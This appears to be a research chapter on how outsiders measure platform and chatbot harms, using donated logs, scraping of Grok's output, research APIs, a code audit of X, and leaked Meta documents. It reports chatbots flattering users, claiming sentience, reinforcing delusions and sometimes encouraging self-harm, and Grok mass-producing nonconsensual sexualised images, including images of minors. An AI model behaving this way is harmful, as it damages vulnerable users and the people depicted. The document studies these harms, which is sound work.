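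The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom, used a similar project, Citizen Browser, to check whether Facebook kept its promises. Facebook said in January 2021 that it would stop recommending political groups, but it was still recommending them six months later. The Markup (2021) also found that Facebook had promoted anti-vaccine content after promising not to. Confirmed instances are enough to show that a company has broken such a promise, so the selection of participants matters less than it would for estimating a rate.

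New York University's Ad Observatory asked Facebook users to install Ad Observer, an extension that recorded the political adverts they saw and how advertisers had targeted them. *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory; Academicians and Journalists Fire Back*, by the NYU Center for Cybersecurity, dates the project to 15 September 2020. The project found that Facebook sometimes failed to label political adverts, which outsiders could not have discovered from the company's own list of labelled adverts.

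Shortly before the US election that November, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop using the extension and take down their results (Flux, 2021). On 3 August 2021, Facebook announced it had disabled their accounts. Laura Edelson, one of the project's leaders, said Facebook did this hours after the team told it they were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. Facebook said it disabled the accounts because the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and links to profiles, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*.

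Facebook also cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC called that claim inaccurate and supported the project. Mozilla, which had audited the extension's privacy, also rejected Facebook's argument. Even so, Edelson and McCoy (2021) said in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that they had to suspend investigations into vaccine misinformation, distrust in elections and the Capitol riot.

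AlgorithmWatch began its Instagram project in March 2020, and about 1,500 volunteers installed its extension over 14 months. The group concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing particular kinds of bodies, and that politicians reached more people when their posts contained no text. Facebook, which owns Instagram, denied both findings. The newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* used the same data to show that posts from the far right appeared higher in users' feeds.

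In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Facebook's ban on automated collection and violated the GDPR by capturing other users' pictures. Facebook threatened "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch had designed the extension so that Facebook could not identify the volunteers, but the group could not afford a court case. It closed the project on 13 July and deleted its data, though its media partners kept anonymised copies.

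The disputes strengthened calls for a legal right of access. The DSA now provides one, but Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that regulators had approved no requests for non-public data under Article 40(4) by mid-September 2026.

### Conversations with chatbots

Conversations with chatbots are private, so outsiders mostly depend on users to donate their records. Some collections are now large. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

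The most detailed evidence of serious harm comes from a much smaller group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and journalists referred others. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, that they could not process, or that showed no signs of delusion.

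After reading samples, the team drew up 53 labels and reduced them to 28, such as "the user endorses a delusion" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient". An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message matched each label. Most labels applied at a score of 7 or more, but those for self-harm and violence required 9. In a check of 560 labelling decisions, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones.

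Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o, claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Most of the paper says the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but one passage gives 17%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

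These figures describe 19 severe cases and cannot show how common such cases are. The study did not apply the same labels to ordinary users' conversations for comparison, so it is unclear whether 37.5% is unusually high or whether the chatbot flatters everyone that often. The logs also do not show what the donors would have believed without a chatbot.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of comparing groups of donors. The researchers collected 187,093 conversations from 766 ChatGPT users and asked each donor to complete a standard depression questionnaire. The 195 donors with at least moderate symptoms sought support in 11.3% of the conversations sampled, compared with 5.3% for the other donors. ChatGPT suggested professional help at similar rates in the two groups' health-related conversations (16.9%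 and 16.0%, respectively).

Once the researchers controlled for topic, model and other factors, they no longer found that ChatGPT agreed uncritically more often with donors who had more symptoms. Anyone studying only depressed users could easily have mistaken this agreement for a response specific to depression. Sehgal and colleagues cannot say whether using ChatGPT affected anyone's symptoms.

### Who influences whom

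A long log records the order of messages, which gives some indication of whether the chatbot influenced the user or only repeated the user's ideas. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, modelled this with the same 19 donors. In their model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will also be delusional, and the effect fades with each turn. After t turns, one message still adds

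β × e^(−λt)

to the log-odds, where β is the initial strength of its influence and λ is how fast it fades. The researchers estimated separate values for the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and each side's influence on itself.

The user's influence on the chatbot was much stronger at first than the chatbot's influence on the user (β = 5.68, against 1.25), but it faded faster (λ = 1.51, against 0.86). After a little over two turns, the chatbot's influence on the user was larger. On average, the strongest influence came from the chatbot's own earlier messages. A model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data significantly worse.

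This is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo delusions, but it isn't proof. Some outside cause, such as lack of sleep, could have made a user's messages more delusional over the same period, and the model's estimate of the chatbot's influence would include part of that change. The chatbot's own delusions may also have persisted partly because long conversations stayed on one subject. An experiment could settle the matter, but inducing delusions in people would be unethical.

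Researchers can, however, give the same conversation to a different chatbot. Moore, Mock and colleagues (*DelusionEval*, 2026) took 589 excerpts from 18 donors and had newer models write replies at the same points in the conversations. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 86.2% of the replies tested for it. The newer GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%.

Most of that comparison's baseline came from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's rate was only 50.3% when the team ran it again on the same excerpts. The team had chosen excerpts with bad original replies, so a second attempt would probably look better even if the model had not improved. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a fairer measure of progress. Long histories made some behaviour worse. With 350 earlier messages added, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers did not release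 these longer histories because they could not reliably remove all identifying details.

### Harms that only the conversations reveal

Outsiders can use donated logs to see how a harmful conversation developed over weeks or months, and which side introduced an idea. Testers can imitate the user in such a conversation, but they have to guess what a person in that state would write. Chats that emerge in lawsuits are the only other regular way for outsiders to see the real exchange. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, in which the chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers.

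Written accounts from users leave much of this out. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports from affected people and their relatives and friends, also gathered by the Human Line Project. Only about half of the 102 reports that clearly described delusions mentioned the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The rest may have omitted it, since the survey did not ask about it systematically.

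Logs can also reveal patterns that donors don't regard as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 conversations from 110 users of Character.AI and Replika, another companion app, after excluding those that consisted only of role-play. Five annotators looked for signs of overreliance, such as treating the chatbot as the main source of comfort or leaving important decisions to it. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of conversations and visible harm in 10.5%. The donors had not volunteered because of an injury, so these figures reflect ordinary companion use better than the delusion studies do, but they still don't estimate rates across all users. Hospital records can help supply the population totals that donated logs lack. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, used them to estimate how common chatbot-related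 psychosis was among patients, but these records cover only people who sought care.

Collecting and analysing logs can be fairly quick. Moore, Anthis and colleagues kept their survey open from September 2025 to January 2026 and published in March 2026, about six months after recruitment began. Sehgal and colleagues recruited in spring 2026 and published in July. Nguyen and colleagues reused a collection whose latest messages dated from August 2025, and their paper appeared 15 months later.

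Much of the delay comes before anyone donates records. Morrin and colleagues received 86 reports that gave a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. The first detailed analysis of logs came roughly five to twelve months after the harms that began in that period.

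## Scraping and other uses of public data

When a system's output is public, researchers can collect it themselves and don't need donors. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network, X. Anyone can reply to a picture on X and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. In the winter of 2025–26, X users had Grok undress women and children in pictures on a huge scale, and outsiders published the first large analysis within about a week.

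Scraping is the automated collection of data that a service displays publicly. A scraper may load pages as a browser would or query an API, an interface through which a platform supplies data to other programs. Researchers can also buy data from analytics companies that collect posts continuously.

### From posts to an estimate

To estimate how common a harm is, researchers go through five steps:

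1. They define the population, for example every image that Grok's account posted on X between 29 December and 8 January.
2. They collect the posts, ideally with the time of each post and the request that led to it.
3. If there are too many posts to examine, they draw a random sample.
4. They classify each sampled post under a written definition, by hand or with an AI model.
5. They extrapolate by multiplying the harmful share of the sample by the size of the population.

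If k of n sampled posts are harmful and the population contains N posts, the estimated total is

N × k/n.

The 95% margin of sampling error is about ±1.96 × N × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p = k/n. This margin covers only chance differences between samples and does not account for posts missed during collection, wrong labels or any error in N.

Without the total number of posts (N), a count covers only the posts that researchers happened to see. On 31 December, the AI detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was watching, a rate it called conservative, according to the news site Indicator. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, later estimated an average of 190 sexualised images a minute over 11 days, using a broader definition and an estimate of everything Grok had posted.

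Scraping shows what people or systems have published, but not who saw it or whether a recommender promoted it. It usually reveals little about causes either. Grok was an exception because its own account posted every image, usually directly below the request.

### The Grok images

The first press report, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025), appeared on the technology site 404 Media on 6 May 2025, eight months before anyone measured the problem. It reported that users were replying to women's photographs with "remove her clothes". Grok answered with pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had noticed the practice. According to *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* (Newcombe), it seems to have caught on first in Kenya, and Grok refused requests for complete nudity.

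According to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that" after the 404 Media report. When an activist asked Grok for an explanation, its reply cited a gap in its safeguards and said its policies would be reviewed. The chatbot generated that reply, and X itself had not commented when 404 Media published. Some of the images stayed up, including one that the fact-checking organisation DUBAWA found with 121,700 views on 24 May.

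In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok.com, which let users generate adult content, including full nudity. On X, requests to undress people increased throughout December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls whose ages it gave as between 12 and 16.

X introduced a feature for editing other people's photographs. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. These totals come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation that used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder.

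AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published the first large-scale analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. *Grok Unleashed* examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud did not filter either collection by content. Gemini, an AI model, recorded whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

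About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

Bouchaud warned that his collection was not exhaustive and did not describe it as a random sample. The 20,000 images also came from only 8,500 users. Images requested by the same person tend to be alike, so they provide less information than 20,000 independent draws would. But sampling error could not plausibly produce a figure of 53% if the true rate were low.

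Officials were already reacting. France opened an investigation on 2 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 9 January (8 January according to the New York Times), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. These users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation the same day. On 14 January, X added restrictions to stop Grok's account from undressing real people.

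In a second measurement, AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. The group took this as a sign that X had installed some safeguards. The payment rule could also have contributed, since paying users may request different kinds of images. Most of the fall happened before X's second announcement, so the announcement probably explains little of it.

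The restrictions did not cover Grok.com or Grok's app. AI Forensics and the magazine Wired had reported on 7 January that the website produced far more explicit material than the account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 of users' conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. It did not explain how it chose them, so they do not show how common such material was in private use. The group reported images of suspected minors to French regulators.

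After X announced the restrictions, nine reporters tested them for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised images in large numbers, but the chatbot still sometimes sexualised people's photographs, even when the reporters told it the subjects did not consent. In June, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

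People were already using Grok to undress women in images by 6 May 2025, at least eight months before AI Forensics published its report. The report came seven days after the editing feature launched on 29 December. The images had been public all along, so a smaller study would have been possible in May, although access to X's data was a problem. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes how X rejected a request that AlgorithmWatch made in June 2025 for data on nudifying tools.

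### How many images there were

CCDH published its estimate on 22 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days, and classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation, which scales this share up to an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images. Each sampled image represents about 231 images, so the 101 sexualised images of likely children in the sample give an estimate of 23,338.

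The formula gives the larger figure a sampling error of only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images on either side of three million. The estimate for children rests on only 101 cases, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Errors in classification add more uncertainty. CCDH used the AI model GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 95% on a measure called F1, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that really belong in the category, with recall, the share of images in the category that the model flags. The corrected total is

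flagged images × precision / recall.

If precision and recall are equal, the false alarms and the misses cancel out. But an F1 of 95% could also mean perfect precision and 90.5% recall, which would raise the total to 3.3 million, or perfect recall and 90.5% precision, which would lower it to 2.7 million. If the score applies to the "sexualised" label, the possible classification error is about ten times the sampling error.

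For rare categories, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If the model had wrongly flagged 1% of the other 19,899 images as sexualised images of children, there would have been about 200 false cases, twice the number of real ones. CCDH therefore checked every image of a child by hand and kept only those whose subjects were clearly minors.

This kind of check cannot find images that the model missed. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) compared three detectors, the best of which found 75.3% of the images containing a child. If CCDH's model had missed the same share, the estimate would rise from 23,000 to about 31,000, with sampling error giving a range of 25,000 to 37,000. CCDH used a different model on different images, so these figures only illustrate how much the miss rate could affect the estimate.

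Conger and colleagues arrived at 1.8 million mainly because they counted only women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1–7 January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the images most likely showed sexualised women, and 41% of 4.4 million is 1.8 million. Requiring two models to agree also lowers the estimate. If each model finds 95% of the images it should, the pair finds only about 90%. The large sample reduces the margin of sampling error to just over a tenth of a percentage point, but it does not reduce these misses.

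CCDH's definition was also broader because it covered men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. According to The Independent, almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women, which is close to the New York Times's figure. Bouchaud's percentages give a similar share for women, although most of his images predated the surge.

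| Study | Images | Period | What it counted | Share | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | 43% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | About 43% |

The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed everything she could see from Grok's account over 24 hours in early January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), while CCDH's estimate works out at about 11,400. But she put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%, according to TechSpot, compared with CCDH's 65%. She may have seen only part of the output, or that day may have been unusual.

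None of these totals is a count of victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not examine the requests, so its figure includes both images that Grok invented from a text description and edited photographs of real people. One person may also appear in many images. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* instead studied 1,625 abusive requests, 72% of which concerned images of women. Because the sample contains only abusive requests, it shows whom users targeted but not how often users made such requests.

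Estimates also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. The 23,000 figure comes from CCDH, and it was the middle of a range that started at about 19,000. CCDH's category also included children in swimwear and did not follow a legal definition of abuse material.

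### Scraping compared with research interfaces

An official research interface seems simpler than scraping and carries less legal risk. Most of the largest platforms use such interfaces to meet their duty under Article 40(12) of the DSA to share public data with researchers. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) tested how much of the content users see is available through these interfaces. The researchers collected more than 4,000 recommended posts with two sock-puppet accounts, one on Instagram from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and the other on TikTok in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Between March and June 2025, they looked up the same posts through the interfaces of TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram.

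The researchers could obtain about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For the available posts, the interfaces supplied 17% of the data fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser and 42% of those that Instagram sends. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record content warnings, fact-checks or limits on a post's reach. Researchers would need this information to study how a platform handles harmful material.

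The Instagram figure reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed. For much of the study, researchers could fully download posts only from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49.35% of the posts in the feed came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. These lower minimums would have excluded 11.45% and 2.47% of the same posts, respectively.

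On TikTok, disappearing posts could account for most of the gap. By 4 March 2025, 23.3% of the recorded posts were no longer available on TikTok, so anyone who started scraping that day would have missed almost as many posts as were missing from the interface. The percentages for data fields are less certain, because Bekavac and Mayer based the Instagram comparison on a single post and the TikTok figure comes from other researchers' work in July 2023.

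Disappearing posts are a particular problem for anyone looking for harm, because they are not a random selection. Only 53.57% of the political posts in the TikTok feed remained online in March, compared with 79.15% of the others. Between 32.5% and 42% of the missing posts, depending on the date of the check, had already exceeded 100,000 plays. Only 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's Grok sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. A researcher who began collecting that day would have found about 29 of the 101 images and estimated fewer than 7,000 such images instead of 23,000.

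Research interfaces make this loss worse. TikTok can take 48 hours to add a new video, and Meta can take four days to include a new account, so a post removed before then never appears. Stories and live streams never appear either. Both companies also require researchers to delete data on posts that are no longer available, and TikTok requires them to refresh their collections at least every 30 days to find such posts. These rules protect people who have deleted something, but they also remove evidence of posts that the platform took down.

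Scraping on the day of publication avoids most of these losses. An interface is still useful for studying older posts that remain online and for covering accounts that no test user would encounter. For a fast-moving harm, it is best to scrape first and use the interface later to fill gaps. Meta's limit of 1,000 queries in any seven days also makes continuous monitoring through the interface hard.

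### Reading published code

Source code is another kind of public data. X released much of its recommendation software in March 2023, and Musk said this would let outsiders determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the system would probably show users. Bekavac and Mayer's audit, published in November 2026, tested this claim on the September 2025 version of the code.

The release contains about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer started with the code that assembles a user's timeline and traced each decision back to the component that made it. They set aside anything the timeline never used. For each remaining component, they recorded whether the release contained both its logic and its settings, only its logic, only a call to an outside service, or only a name. They used AI models to help trace references between files and checked the results themselves.

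Some rules were fully visible. The main ranking process discards posts more than 48 hours old. By default, it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author, and by another 0.75 if the post is a reply. A reply from someone the viewer does not follow therefore keeps about 56% of its score (0.75 × 0.75), unless X has changed these values on its own servers.

The code also shows a change in how X treated paying subscribers. In 2023, the software multiplied their posts' scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. This fits Efstratiou and colleagues' finding that verification status helped explain the greater visibility of right-leaning accounts. The 2025 version no longer runs these multipliers and instead passes subscriber status to a ranking model. Outsiders cannot tell whether that raises or lowers a post's score.

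The most important of the 13 dead ends concerns the ranking itself. X calculates a post's basic score as

Σ wᵢpᵢ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that the viewer will react in a certain way, such as liking or replying, and wᵢ is the weight X gives to that reaction. The model that predicts the probabilities is not in the release. The release lists 30 weights, but all of them are set to zero, and X supplies the real values when the system runs. Anyone can read the formula, but nobody outside X can use it to work out which behaviour the company rewards.

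X also uses Grok to label posts as spam, violent or low quality, which further limits what outsiders can learn from the code. The code shows where filters use some of these labels, but not the instructions or definitions Grok uses to assign them. Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for tracking and does not affect recommendations. Nothing in the release contradicts that, but an unreleased component could still use the label.

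Old code can also mislead an auditor. The researchers found 36 references to missing settings in files that the 2025 timeline no longer used. If they had not checked whether the code was still in use, they would have reported features that X had already abandoned. Even code that appeared active might differ from what X runs. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the public version had received only two substantial updates by the time of the audit. The audit does not cover the rewritten version that X published separately in January 2026.

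Reading the code therefore did not reveal a harm to any user, but it did show outsiders what to test or ask for. For example, they could create matched accounts with and without a subscription, or request the 30 weights under Article 40(4).

### How operators respond

Many platforms have restricted or closed the APIs that researchers once used, and access to the replacements often comes with conditions. Some platforms require researchers to submit drafts before publication, according to a European Commission report that Bekavac and Mayer cite, and researchers worry that this lets the company influence the results.

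Operators have also gone to court. X sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data that showed a rise in hate speech after Musk bought the company. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate in January 2026. The suit didn't stop CCDH from studying X again, but smaller groups may not be able to take that risk, as AlgorithmWatch's withdrawal from Instagram showed. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, and that X is contesting the decision in court with the US government's support.

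An operator can also change what outsiders find without blocking anyone. Meta's Ad Library is a public database of adverts on Facebook and Instagram that people can search by keyword. Reuters (2025) obtained internal documents showing that Meta had tried to make scam adverts harder for Japanese regulators to find there. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity, and it knew that the regulators used searches of the library as a simple test of Meta's performance.

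Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scams. They repeated those searches and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms. One document described the aim as making problematic material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". After a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 scam adverts in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the rule.

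Meta then used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. It compiled lists of keywords for each country to imitate what regulators might search for. It also changed the library to show only active adverts by default, which hid those it had already blocked, and to rerun its fraud checks on any advert that appeared in a new search. Managers had proposed removing keyword search, but Meta kept it because it feared the regulators' reaction.

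Andy Stone, a spokesperson for Meta, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about removing scams. He said that fewer scam adverts in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year. The deletions removed real scams, but they also made the search results an unreliable measure of the total. If 10,000 scam adverts are running and 500 of them contain words a regulator searches for, deleting those 500 cuts the number of scams by 5% but reduces the number the regulator finds to zero.

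Regulators can make this harder by changing their search terms often, sampling adverts at random, or comparing the library with adverts that volunteers record on their own screens. In the Japanese case, outsiders could see the number of search results falling, but it took Meta's own documents to show whether Meta was reducing fraud generally or cleaning up only the searches that officials made.

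## Leaked documents and documents released in court

Anyone who used Facebook in 2024 could come across a scam advert, but only Meta's own files could show how many the company thought it was running and which remedies its managers had rejected. Outsiders get such files mainly when an employee leaks them or a lawsuit forces the company to hand them over.

Internal documents also make it possible to divide the delay in two. If a harm begins at time O, the operator learns of it at K and the public learns of it at P, then

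P − O = (K − O) + (P − K).

The first period is the time the operator takes to find the harm, which reflects how closely it watches its own system. The second is the time between the operator's discovery and the public's. When the published material includes a method, as internal surveys and experiments usually do, the detection delay is the sum of the two periods.

### Sophie Zhang and fake popularity

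Sophie Zhang joined Facebook as a data scientist in January 2018 and worked on fake engagement, meaning likes, comments and shares that do not come from real people. Facebook allowed each person one account but let that account run many Pages, which were meant for businesses and public figures. Pages could like and comment, so one person could give hundreds of them human names and photographs and make their activity look like that of many different people.

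In August 2018 Zhang found a crowd of fake users supporting Juan Orlando Hernández, the president of Honduras. About 46,500 of the roughly 59,100 users who had liked his posts over six weeks in June and July were fake. Facebook removed the network in July 2019 and announced the removal, but did not disclose that an employee had reported it about 11 months earlier. In August 2019 Zhang reported a larger operation in Azerbaijan, which Facebook removed in October 2020.

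The public learned of these delays through a memo of about 6,600 words that Zhang posted for her colleagues when Facebook fired her. BuzzFeed News published parts of it on 14 September 2020, and the Guardian followed in April 2021 with a series based on her documents. Zhang said managers gave little priority to manipulation in small countries. Facebook rejected her account of its priorities and pointed to the more than 100 networks it had taken down.

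An outsider might have spotted the fake Pages, since their likes were public. But connecting them to a person who also ran the president's own Page required Facebook's internal records.

### The Facebook Files

Frances Haugen worked at Facebook as a product manager from June 2019 to May 2021 and copied thousands of pages from its internal network before she left. The Wall Street Journal used them for its series "The Facebook Files", which began on 13 September 2021. Haugen revealed her identity on 3 October and testified to the US Senate two days later. Other people had done most of the research she copied. It covered several unrelated harms, two of which became especially well known.

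One was a change to how Facebook ranked posts. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people. The documents showed how Facebook scored these interactions. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, a post with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while one with 20 likes, ten angry reactions and ten long comments would earn 370. X left weights of this kind out of the code it published.

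By April 2019, Facebook staff had recorded complaints from European political parties that the ranking change was pushing them towards negative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2020, staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that its software predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for political and health content, but according to an internal account of the meeting, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if doing so reduced interactions. Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. The Journal published its story on the ranking change on 15 September 2021.

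Facebook replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, which in some countries had been growing for decades. A later experiment partly supports this. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, working with Meta, switched a random group of users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election and reported in *Science* in 2023 that their political attitudes did not measurably change. But the experiment tested the 2020 algorithm on individual users, so it can't show how the 2018 change affected what parties and publishers posted. The parties' complaints are direct evidence of that effect, though the parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tone.

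The other harm was to teenage girls on Instagram. According to a slide from 2019, the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. According to another, posted internally in March 2020, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The Journal published these findings on 14 September 2021.

Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, responded on 26 September that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers and that none of it measured cause and effect. She also said that the 32% referred only to girls who already had body image problems, and that 22% of the same group said Instagram made them feel better. The survey asked about 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety. For each of the 11 problems other than body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things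 worse.

The point about sample size applies to the small interview studies but not to the surveys, which reached thousands of people. She is right about the group surveyed, and Facebook's own staff wrote the misleading summary "one in three teenage girls". The same problem affected a finding on suicidal thoughts. Among teenagers who had such thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook calculated that this was about 1% of everyone surveyed. The 1% figure better reflects how common the problem was, but it would still mean 10,000 people in every million.

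### Meta's estimates of scam advertising

Jeff Horwitz, who had reported on Haugen's documents for the Journal, later obtained a new set of files on Meta (formerly Facebook) for Reuters. The resulting stories began to appear on 6 November 2025 and drew on documents from the previous four years. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces them.

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. A document from December 2024 put the number of "higher risk" scam adverts, those with clear signs of fraud, at 15 billion a day, and another put the revenue from them at about $7 billion a year. The main estimates were about a year old when Reuters published them, but Meta's staff had been writing about the surge in fraud since 2022, when they acknowledged in one document a "lack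 of investment" in automated detection.

The documents also showed why suspected frauds could keep advertising. Meta banned advertisers only if its software rated them at least 95% likely to be frauds. Suspects with lower scores had to pay more to win Meta's auctions for advertising space. If the scores were accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be frauds were frauds, and all 100 could keep buying adverts at a higher price. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesperson, said the surcharge was meant to make suspects less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly.

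Meta had also studied a stronger remedy, verifying the identity of every advertiser. Staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue ($7.9 billion at 2024 levels), and thought Meta could introduce it in any country within six weeks. In Meta's tests in places that required verification, such as Taiwan, scam adverts fell by as much as 29%, although many of the blocked adverts then ran in other countries. Policy staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, but Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it, for reasons not given in the documents.

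The China figures are the best evidence that Meta could have reduced the harm. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned adverts from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Other things may have changed over the same months. An outsider could not have measured either the fall or the rise.

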